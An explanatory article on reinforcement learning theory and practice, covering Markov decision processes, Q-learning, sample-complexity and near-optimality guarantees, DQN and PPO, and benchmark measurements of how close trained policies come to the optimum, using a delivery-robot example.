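# Near-optimal policies from reinforcement learning and the assessment of their risks

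## Decision problems, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have trained backgammon players, walking robots and language models this way. In the opening chapter of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) identify trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the field's two main distinguishing features.

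Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The goal is the optimal policy, which has the highest average reward, but training usually produces one that is only near-optimal. A policy with a high average reward can still lead to harm in a small share of runs, and the average does not show how large that share is. Both the average reward and the share of harmful runs depend on the policy and its environment, so a precise account of either has to begin by describing the environment.

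### The Markov decision process

The usual model of a decision problem in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers developed in the 1950s for decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. An MDP specifies the states, the actions available in each, the average immediate reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. A discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

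In a small example with invented figures, a delivery robot at a depot can reach its customer through a yard or along a corridor.

| Action at the depot | Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | Delivery | 98% | 10 |
| Yard | Collision | 2% | 0 |
| Corridor | Delivery | 100% | 9.7 |

Every outcome ends the run. The yard pays slightly more for a delivery (it might be the faster route), and the corridor never fails.

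In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto treat everything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. This includes a robot's own motors and sensors, so the boundary between agent and environment can lie inside the robot. By this rule, the 2% covers both a brake that fails and a pedestrian who steps out. The reward calculation is also outside the agent because it defines the task.

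"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the description of the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the yard is more dangerous after rain, for example, the modeller has to split "at the depot" into a wet state and a dry one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, notes that one can always restore the property by including the past in the state, though this makes the set of states much larger. The basic model also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed over time. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, concede that this assumption may be disappointing, since changing environments are one of the reasons for building systems that learn.

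### Policies, returns and values

A policy, written $\pi$, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. "Always take the yard" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once more:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

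Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. Most of the theory relies on the right-hand form, in which the return from step $t$ equals the next reward plus the discounted return from step $t+1$.

Kaelbling and colleagues say the discount factor $\gamma$ can be interpreted as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or as a mathematical device that keeps an infinite sum finite. Under the survival interpretation, Murphy relates $\gamma = 1 - 1/T$ to an agent that expects to last about $T$ steps, so $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to about 20 steps.

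The best action can depend on how one counts future rewards. Kaelbling and colleagues built a small environment with three possible opening actions. If one adds up the rewards of the first five steps, the first action is best, with 6 against 0 for each of the others. If runs never end and rewards are discounted with $\gamma = 0.9$, the second is best, with 59.0 against 58.5 for the third and 16.2 for the first. If one looks only at the long-run average reward per step, the third is best. "Optimal" therefore means optimal by a stated criterion. From here on, that criterion is the expected return, which is the average return over all the runs a policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

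For the robot, the policy that always takes the yard has an expected return of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8, and the corridor policy has 9.7. By this criterion the yard is the better choice, although each run through it returns either 10 or 0.

The criterion relies on an assumption that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which says that maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal captures all that people mean by goals and purposes. The mathematics of MDPs does not prove this hypothesis.

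Most learning methods estimate expected returns state by state. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. At the depot, $Q$ is 9.8 for the yard and 9.7 for the corridor under any policy, because the run ends after one action.

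The value of a state is always defined under a policy, and in longer tasks it can differ greatly from the immediate reward. Sutton and Barto use a five-by-five board on which one special cell gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to a cell near the edge, where each attempt to leave the board gives a reward of −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the special cell has a value of 8.8 for an agent that moves at random, which is less than 10 because the agent is likely to bump into the edge afterwards. Under the best policy the same cell has a value of 24.4, since the agent walks straight back and collects the 10 again every five steps.

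### The Bellman optimality equation

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, and where there are several they share the same value function, $V^*$. That function satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

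The left side is the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state $s$. On the right, $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for the next step if the agent takes action $a$. The sum weights the value of each possible next state $s'$ by its probability. The factor $\gamma$ shrinks this sum because those rewards start one step later, and $\max_a$ takes the largest value of the bracket over all actions. There is one such equation for each state, and for a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1 the system has exactly one solution.

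At the depot, delivery and collision both end the run, so the states that follow have value 0 and the equation reduces to $V^*(\text{depot}) = \max(9.8,\ 9.7) = 9.8$.

We can add an approach road as a state before the depot. From there, the robot can only drive on to the depot, for no reward. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value of the approach road is 0 + 0.95 × 9.8 = 9.31. A state one step further back would have a value of 0.95 × 9.31, or about 8.84. In this way, values pass backwards from the end of a run to its beginning. The value of the next state already accounts for all later rewards, so an agent that knows $V^*$ can act optimally over the long term by looking one step ahead.

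Summing up the outcomes in one number also discards information. A guaranteed delivery worth 9.8 would give the approach road the same value of 9.31, so one cannot tell from this value whether a collision is possible.

### Chance, randomness and ignorance

A problem like this one involves several kinds of uncertainty, all called "probability". The 2% chance of a collision on each trip through the yard is a property of the environment, so training doesn't change it. Training can only change how often the robot goes through the yard.

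A policy can add its own randomness to that of the environment. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the depot collides in 1% of its runs and has an expected return of 9.75, halfway between the two deterministic policies, although the yard is as dangerous as before. A fully observed MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but random choices help a learner by making it try actions it would otherwise neglect.

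*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected return as an average over the dynamics of the environment, any randomness in the policy, and the starting state. This definition does not depend on what the learner knows.

Yet a learner usually starts out not knowing the probabilities. More data reduces this ignorance, though not the danger in the yard. Suppose the robot averages the returns it has seen. After 50 clean trips through the yard, it would estimate the yard's value at 10 instead of the true 9.8 and have no sign that collisions happen. The probability of 50 clean trips in a row is 0.98 to the power 50, about 36%. A learner can also underestimate the return. Kaelbling and colleagues give the estimate for a learner that begins by treating all success rates as equally likely. After $w$ successes in $n$ trials, it puts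 the chance of the next success at $(w+1)/(n+2)$. Ten clean trips then give 11/12, or an estimated return of about 9.17, which makes the corridor look better. The yard needs 32 clean trips in a row before its estimate overtakes the corridor's.

### When the state is hidden

So far the robot has known its state. Many agents receive only an observation, a partial or noisy sign of the state, and the model then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Murphy's example is an image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each of which may require a different action. Suppose the 2% collision risk in the yard comes from a forklift that works there on one trip in ten. The robot collides with probability 20% when the forklift is there and never collides otherwise. A robot that could see the forklift from the depot would take the corridor on those trips and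 the yard on the rest. It would average 9.97 and never crash. A robot that cannot see it averages at most 9.8, with one collision in fifty trips. When the state is hidden, the ideal agent keeps a belief state, a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed and done. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and uses them to choose its actions. Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", and practical agents instead use a stretch of recent observations or a learned memory.

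### Learning, planning and imitation

With the robot's table of probabilities, the optimal policy can be worked out by hand. This is planning with a known model, and methods for it also exist for much larger problems. Policy iteration, as Vernade and colleagues describe it, alternates between computing the values of the current policy and switching to the highest-valued action in each state, and eventually reaches an optimal policy.

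In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without a table of transition probabilities and has to act to find out what its actions do. Sutton and Barto, in their *Introduction*, describe the problem as the optimal control of incompletely known MDPs. Some agents use their experience to estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with the estimates, while others learn values or a policy directly. Both approaches need experience, and a real robot can collide with things while gathering it. This is one reason why, as Vernade and colleagues recount, the field grew up around simulators, where an agent can go through millions of interactions, often with no safety constraints.

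Imitation relies on examples of what to do. A robot that copies a human driver who always takes the corridor will take it too, without needing rewards. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds out its immediate reward and the next state after each action, but never which action would have been best in the long run. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this the most important difference from learning by example. A robot that has just received a reward of 10 in the yard still has to try the corridor to learn that it yields a reward of 9.7. When rewards arrive many steps after the decisions that led to them, the agent must also work out which decisions were responsible.

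Exact planning can be impractical even when the rules are known. Backgammon has simple, public rules but about $10^{20}$ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Learning from play avoids this computation by concentrating on the positions that actually come up. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro trained this way, played with exceptional skill, yet Sutton and Barto think it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of the game's states. Bad decisions in states that the agent almost never meets barely lower the expected return, because those states have almost no weight in it.

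## What "near-optimal" means and what can be proved

Whether a player like TD-Gammon counts as near-optimal depends on which states we include, since its bad decisions came in positions it almost never reached. The usual theoretical definition includes every state. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, call a policy $\pi$ ε-optimal if

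$$V^\pi(s) \ge V^*(s) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here ε (epsilon) is an amount of expected return, in the same units as the reward. A weaker version applies the condition only to the states where runs start. A player that plays badly in rare positions could meet the weaker version but fail the full one.

The best expected return at the robot's depot is 9.8, so the corridor policy, with an expected return of 9.7, is 0.1-optimal. With ε = 0.1, every policy at the depot is near-optimal, whether it collides in 2% of its runs or never collides.

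Whether ε is small depends on the scale of the returns. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so ε = 1 is 1% of that limit.

### The probability in the guarantee

A learner works from random samples, which may be unrepresentative. The theorems therefore guarantee an ε-optimal policy only with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) bounds the chance that the learner returns a worse policy.

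Suppose the robot tries the yard 50 times, averages the returns, and from then on takes whichever route has the higher figure. Its estimate for the yard is 10 after no collisions, 9.8 after one, and 9.6 or less after two or more. It settles on the corridor if there are two or more collisions, which has a probability of about 26%. For ε = 0.05, this procedure has δ = 0.26. For ε = 0.1, it cannot fail because both routes qualify.

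The 26% is a share of training attempts, not of trips through the yard. In this example, the failed attempts are the ones that produce a robot that never collides.

### Value iteration

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can get as close to the optimum as it likes by value iteration. It keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and the starting entries can be any numbers, such as zeros. In each sweep it replaces every entry by

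$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a').$$

This uses the Bellman optimality equation as an update rule. For the robot with its approach road and γ = 0.95, the first sweep sets the yard's entry to 9.8 and the corridor's to 9.7. The approach road's entry stays at 0 because the old table still had zeros for the depot. The second sweep sets it to 9.31. The table is then exact, so a third sweep changes nothing.

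In tasks where states recur, the table may never become exact, but its error shrinks at a known rate. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the short proof. Take two tables that differ by at most $d$ in any entry. The largest entry for each next state then also differs by at most $d$ between them. Averaging over the next states cannot increase this difference, the rewards cancel, and the factor γ shrinks what is left to γ$d$. Now let one of the two tables be the correct one, $Q^*$. A sweep leaves $Q^*$ unchanged because it solves the Bellman equation, so the sweep must move the other table closer to it:

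$$\|Q_k - Q^*\|_\infty \le \gamma^k\, \|Q_0 - Q^*\|_\infty$$

The double bars stand for the largest error in any entry, and $k$ is the number of sweeps. With γ = 0.99 and a starting error of 100, 459 sweeps bring the error below 1. The number of sweeps needed does not depend on the number of states, although each sweep goes through all of them.

### Q-learning

Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989 for agents that do not know the transition probabilities. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, observes a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and moves one entry of its table part of the way towards a target $y$:

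$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,y - Q(s,a)\,\big], \qquad \text{where} \quad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The learning rate α (alpha) sets the size of each step. Value iteration averages over all possible next states at once, whereas Q-learning uses only the next state that occurred and averages through many small steps.

Suppose the robot's entry for the yard is 10 after a series of clean trips, the corridor's is 9.7, and α = 0.1. The next trip through the yard ends in a collision. The reward is 0 and nothing follows, so the target is 0 and the yard's entry falls to 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9, below the corridor's. If the robot always takes the route with the higher entry, it will never enter the yard again and never correct the mistake. If it sometimes tries the other route, 12 clean trips in a row will raise the yard's entry back above 9.7, until the next collision lowers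 it again.

The conditions for convergence deal with both problems. In 1992, Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof that Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 in a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity, so that the entry can move any distance. Their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. A rate of 1/$n$ on the $n$th visit meets both requirements on the rates and makes the yard's entry the plain average of the returns seen there.

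On the approach road, the target is 0.95 times the larger of the two depot entries. The robot is updating one estimate from another, rather than from an amount it has collected, which is called bootstrapping. The target uses the entry for the better-looking route even when the robot then takes the other one to explore. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, which learns about one policy from the behavior of another.

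Taking the larger of two noisy estimates also introduces an upward bias. In the 50-trip procedure above, the larger estimate averages 9.85 over all training attempts, although the depot's true value is only 9.8.

### How many samples a guarantee needs

Convergence in the limit does not establish how good a policy is after a million steps. To study this, theorists usually start by giving the learner a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. This removes the problem of exploration. The simplest method queries the simulator $N$ times for each state-action pair, then plans as if the observed frequencies were the true transition probabilities.

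For $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples that is both sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary for an ε-optimal policy is about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With $S$ = 1,000, $A$ = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this comes to 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10¹⁰ samples, or a million for each pair. An action that collides 2% of the time would collide about 20,000 times in its million queries, which is harmless only in a simulator.

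The ε² comes from ordinary averaging, where halving the error takes four times the data. For 1/(1 − γ), a simple argument gives a fourth power rather than the cube. Values range up to 1/(1 − γ), so the estimated value of the next step is off by roughly 1/((1 − γ)√$N$). If that error builds up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps, the total is 1/((1 − γ)²√$N$), and setting this equal to ε gives the fourth power. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, removed one factor of 1/(1 − γ) by using the fact that the chance variation at each step adds to the variance of the whole return, which cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ)². The variation therefore cannot be at its maximum at every step, and counting it carefully gives the cube.

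They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with what is in effect a machine that gives a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down, and nothing afterwards. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, their formulas give two versions of the machine, which break down with probabilities of 0.337% and 0.300% per step and have values of 75.0 and 77.1, respectively. A learner that can estimate either value to within 1 can also tell the two machines apart, which takes many observations because breakdowns are rare and the two probabilities are close. In the full proof, one slightly better action is hidden among all the state-action pairs, which introduces the factor $SA$.

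The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but their constants are far apart. Azar and colleagues give explicit constants for estimating $Q^*$. With these constants, about 10¹³ samples, or 10⁹ per pair, are sufficient when ε is just under 1 and δ = 5%. The two-machine argument rules out success only below about 3,000 samples per pair. The figure of 10¹⁰ therefore shows how the required number of samples scales, and a particular task may need far fewer because the lower bound describes the hardest cases.

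#### From estimated values to policies

The 2012 result concerned estimates of $Q^*$. Extending it to the policy took longer because the planner picks the policy with the highest value in the estimated model, so the same errors affect both which policy it picks and how good that policy appears. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2013 paper by Azar's group achieved the same rate for policies, but only for ε up to 1/√((1 − γ)$S$), which is 0.32 in our example. In 2018, Sidford and colleagues extended the range to ε = 1 with a more complicated algorithm.

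Agarwal and colleagues then proved the bound for the simple method, with any accurate planner and for ε up to 1/√(1 − γ), which is 10 here. For each state, they compared the estimated model with copies in which that state leads only to itself. The copies don't depend on the samples from that state, so standard statistics apply to those samples.

Chen and colleagues credit Li and colleagues' papers from 2020 and 2024 with extending the result to the whole range of ε, up to 100 in our example. Those proofs added small random changes to the rewards, but Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that this step is unnecessary. The 2026 monograph contains a refined proof. Covering large values of ε matters when data are scarce, because the guarantee now holds from around 1/(1 − γ) samples per pair, or 100 here. Q-learning saves memory by not storing a model, but Chen and colleagues report that its standard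 variants need more samples than the optimal rate in some settings.

### When small errors in value change the decision

An agent with an estimated value function usually acts greedily, which means it takes the action that looks best one step ahead. Singh and Yee published a bound in 1994 on what this can cost. If an estimate $\hat V$ is wrong by at most ε in every state, the greedy policy loses at most

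$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

of expected return from any state.

To prove this, take any state $s$ and let $a$ be the greedy action and $a^*$ an optimal one. By the estimate, $a$ looks at least as good as $a^*$:

$$R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V(s') \;\ge\; R(s,a^*) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a^*)\,\hat V(s')$$

Replacing $\hat V$ by the true $V^*$ changes each side by at most γε. The right side then becomes $V^*(s)$, so the greedy action can be worse than the optimal one by at most 2γε, provided the agent acts optimally afterwards:

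$$V^*(s) - \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') \Big] \le 2\gamma\varepsilon$$

However, the agent also acts greedily at every later step. Let $L$ be the largest total loss from any state. The loss from any state $s$ is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ for the present step plus $\gamma L$ for all later steps. This includes the state with the largest loss, so $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which gives the bound $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

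With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the loss can be as large as 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 1.98, which is 198 times the error. If the estimate is a table of action values $Q$, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ). The factor γ drops out because the errors affect the comparison of actions directly instead of one step later.

The robot makes only one decision, so errors cannot build up. Errors just above 0.05 in opposite directions are enough to reverse its choice. If it underestimates the yard's expected return of 9.8 by 0.051 and overestimates the corridor's 9.7 by the same amount, its estimates are 9.749 and 9.751, and it takes the corridor, at a loss of 0.1. If the corridor's return were 9.9, the corridor would be the better route by 0.1, but underestimating it and overestimating the yard by 0.051 each would send every run through the yard. The expected return would fall by about 1%, and the collision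 rate would rise from 0 to 2%.

Because of this amplification, a learner with γ = 0.99 that relies on the bound for $Q$ needs a table accurate to 0.005 to guarantee a loss of at most 1. That is 200 times stricter than ε = 1 and takes 40,000 times as many samples, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ in the example. The direct analysis by Agarwal and colleagues avoids this increase, which is why the separate work on policies was worthwhile.

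### Counting mistakes by how often they happen

The greedy bound assumes the worst error in every state. An exact account of the loss has to weight each mistake by how often the policy makes it, which the performance difference lemma does. Sham Kakade and John Langford published the lemma in 2002. For any two policies π and π′ and a starting state $s_0$,

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,\big[ Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s) \big].$$

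The bracket is the gain from taking action $a$ once and following π afterwards. The weight $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of time that π′ spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The weights sum to 1 over all states.

If the optimal policy takes the place of π, and a learned deterministic policy π takes the place of π′, the lemma gives the loss of the learned policy:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\big[ V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s)) \big]$$

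The formula comes from comparing an agent that follows π for $t$ steps and then acts optimally with one that follows π for $t + 1$ steps first. Their expected returns differ only by the average mistake at the extra step, discounted by $\gamma^t$. Adding up these differences over all steps gives the total loss. For a robot that starts on the approach road and always takes the corridor, the only mistake has size 0.1 and comes one step after the start, so the loss is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. This matches the difference between the optimal return, 9.31, and the robot's return, 0.95 × 9.7 = 9.215.

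The lemma also shows how much a blind spot like those suspected in TD-Gammon lowers the expected return. Suppose the robot reaches a certain state in one run in 10,000, where the right action would earn 10 and the policy's action earns 0. Ignoring discounting, this lowers the expected return by 0.001. The policy is 0.001-optimal from the start of a run, although it fails every time it reaches that state.

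The weights come from the states that the learned policy visits, which may differ from those in its training data. A policy that looks accurate on that data can therefore lose a lot of reward by moving into states that the data barely covers.

### Why the guarantees weaken with neural networks

A game like backgammon has too many states for a table, which needs an entry for each one. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network calculates the values from a limited number of parameters, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. The proof that value iteration converges does not apply to this form of function approximation. A sweep still shrinks the largest error, but the network usually cannot reproduce the resulting table exactly, and fitting the network to the table can add more error than the sweep removed.

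Sutton and Barto's textbook has an example with a single parameter $w$. The estimated value is $w$ for the first state and $2w$ for the second, which follows it. All rewards are 0, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. Suppose the run ends after the second state, γ is 0.99, the learning rate is 0.1 and $w$ starts at 1. The first update at the first state has a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which raises $w$ to 1.098. This also raises the estimate for the second state, and therefore the next target. If the agent updates only at the first state, $w$ grows by 9.8% each time and passes 11,000 after 100 updates.

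The growth needs function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together:

- With a separate table entry for each state, raising the first estimate would not affect the second.
- With complete returns as targets in place of bootstrapped ones, every target would be 0 and $w$ would shrink.
- With data from the policy itself, each update at the first state would come with one at the second, which multiplies $w$ by 0.6 and more than cancels the growth.

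Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. It can cause divergence but doesn't always, and Q-learning with a neural network has all three elements.

Policy iteration has a milder problem when its evaluations are approximate. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains that if each evaluation is accurate to within a fixed amount, the method is stable but does not necessarily converge. For example, the robot might switch back and forth between the yard and the corridor as each new evaluation changes which one looks better. Bertsekas contrasts this with aggregation, which groups similar states and solves the resulting smaller problem. Its policies converge, and its error bound is better by a factor of 1 − γ, which makes it 100 times smaller at γ = 0.99. The remaining error comes from treating different states as the same, so the cause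 is easier to find when an aggregation method performs badly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that there are generally no global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting and warns that the algorithms can settle on a suboptimal policy without any sign of it. The greedy bound still holds for a neural network, but it requires a limit on the error in every state, and tests can only check the states they sample. Researchers must therefore rely mostly on measurement to judge how close a trained network comes to the optimum.

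### What the guarantees are relative to

Even in the tabular case, the theorems measure loss in terms of the stated reward. Small inaccuracies in that reward have a limited effect. Chen and colleagues show that if two reward functions differ by at most $e$ at each step, the value of any policy differs by at most $e$/(1 − γ), which is 1 for $e$ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The effect of a large omission is not limited in this way. If the robot's designers value a collision at −100 but the reward table lists it as 0, the yard policy is exactly optimal by the table. By the designers' standard, its expected return is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, which is 1.9 below the corridor policy's. Putting −100 into the table would correct this, but it would also widen the range of rewards and so increase the number of samples needed for the same ε.

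The guarantees also apply only to the environment that supplied the samples. If the collision rate is 2% in the simulator but 5% in the real yard, the real yard is worth 9.5, and the policy that takes it is 0.2 below the optimum, however many samples the simulator provided. Rawat lists reliance on accurate simulators as one of the main limits on the successes of reinforcement learning.

Finally, a guarantee about the expected return depends on where runs begin, unless it covers every state. The robot that fails only in a state it reaches once in 10,000 runs is 0.001-optimal from its usual starting point. If its operators move it to a building where runs begin in that state, the same policy falls 10 short of the optimal return in every run.

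## How close deep reinforcement learning comes to the optimum

Deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two common deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Neither has a general guarantee of how close it comes to the optimum, so researchers have to measure this.

### Deep Q-networks

DQN replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) applied the method to video games, with the screen image as the only input. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used one network design for 49 Atari games. As Rawat describes it, the network takes four consecutive frames as input, since a single frame can't show which way a ball is moving. It outputs a value for each action.

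The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability it takes a random one. It stores every step in a replay memory as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. To learn, it draws a random batch of stored steps and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average of

$$\Big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \Big)^2.$$

The first two terms are the Q-learning target, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the parameters.

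A network trained to minimize squared error learns averages. Suppose the delivery robot's memory holds 98 clean trips through the yard, each worth 10, and two collisions worth 0. The single value with the smallest average squared error is the mean, so a network that fits this memory perfectly outputs 9.8 for the yard.

Replay lets the agent use each step in many updates, and drawing steps at random breaks up long series of similar frames. It also helps after an unlucky collision like the one in the Q-learning example, because the robot keeps learning from its stored collision-free trips even while it uses the corridor. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching replay off severely damaged DQN's performance.

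The older copy θ⁻ keeps the targets fixed, typically for thousands of steps. This makes training steadier but does not remove the deadly triad. In the two-state example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a frozen copy with $w$ = 1 gives a fixed target of 1.98, and $w$ settles there. When the agent refreshes the copy, the target rises to 3.92. If the agent still updates only at the first state, $w$ grows with each refresh, without limit.

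### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO adjusts the policy itself. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and the algorithm learns a value function alongside the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop with three stages:

1. Several copies of the agent follow the current policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. For each action taken, the algorithm estimates the advantage $\hat A$, which is how much better the outcome was than the value function predicted.
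3. The algorithm makes several passes over this data to improve the policy, then discards the data and starts again.

PPO is a policy gradient method, so it makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely. Making several passes over the same data reduces the amount of experience PPO needs, but it can change the policy far too much based on one batch.

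Suppose the robot takes each route with probability 0.5, and its value function correctly predicts an average return of 9.75. A clean trip through the yard has an advantage of 0.25, a collision −9.75, and a trip along the corridor −0.05. The yard's average advantage is 0.98 × 0.25 − 0.02 × 9.75 = 0.05, so with enough data the robot would learn to prefer the yard. But if a batch of 40 trips, 20 by each route, includes one collision, the yard's average advantage is (19 × 0.25 − 9.75)/20 = −0.25. If the algorithm kept improving the policy on this batch alone, it would push the probability of choosing the yard towards 0. About a third of batches with 20 yard trips contain at least one collision.

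PPO prevents this by clipping. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,\hat A\big),$$

where clip replaces any $\rho$ outside the range by the nearest limit. With $c$ = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20% likelier or a bad one more than 20% less likely. Taking the minimum means that changes which make the objective worse still count in full. For the batch with the collision, the clipped objective is highest when the yard's probability is 0.4. The next batch, which is probably clean, can then move it back up.

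Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three training runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with $c$ = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The negative average comes from one task, where the unclipped version did far worse than a random policy. The best version that replaced clipping with a penalty on large policy changes scored 0.74. These scores don't measure distance from the optimum, because 1 is only the best result in the experiment.

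Clipping remains a standard part of PPO, including when developers train language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation that takes little compute and stands in for a strict limit on how far the policy may move in one update. Such a limit makes sudden collapses less likely, but the policy can still end up far from the best one.

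### Benchmarks with a known optimum

Measuring how far a policy is from optimal requires knowing the optimal return. Calculating that return means solving the Bellman equation for the entire environment, which is rarely possible for tasks that call for deep reinforcement learning. For many standard benchmarks, researchers do not know the number of states.

Some simulated tasks, including one about treating sepsis, are small enough to solve exactly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, did the same for tasks that researchers commonly use to test deep reinforcement learning. Their dataset, BRIDGE, has 155 environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of video games with generated levels) and 33 small grid worlds. They limited runs to between 10 and 200 steps and wrote a program that listed every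 state, which came to tens of millions in the largest environments. Every action in BRIDGE has a fixed result. Within five million steps of training, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117, while neither found one in 36.

In a deterministic environment, an agent can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore made a second version of each environment, in which the previous action repeats with a probability of 25% at each step, and recalculated the optimal returns. PPO solved 96 of these versions and DQN solved 76.

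"Solved" here means that the average return over 100 test runs reached the exact optimum at some point in training. An algorithm that did not solve an environment may therefore have come very close to the optimum or failed completely. The table shows the optimal return in six of the environments with repeated actions, along with the best test averages of PPO, DQN and SQIRL, a simpler algorithm by the same team.

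| Environment | Optimum | PPO | DQN | SQIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 50 steps | 2.69 | 2.84 | 2.42 | 2.47 |
| Alien, 10 steps | 158.13 | 158.1 | 157.2 | 155.7 |
| Atlantis, 50 steps | 4,856.81 | 3,683 | 2,059 | 3,140 |
| Pong, 100 steps | −1.41 | −5.11 | −4.18 | −9.05 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 15 steps | 22.53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DoorKey, 8×8 grid | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Alien, PPO missed the optimum by 0.03, which counts as a failure even though its policy is near-optimal. In Atlantis, it reached about three quarters of the optimal return. In DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key and open a door before it can reach the goal, none of the three algorithms scored within five million steps. All three also scored exactly 0 in more than a dozen other environments, including several mazes and the opening of Montezuma's Revenge.

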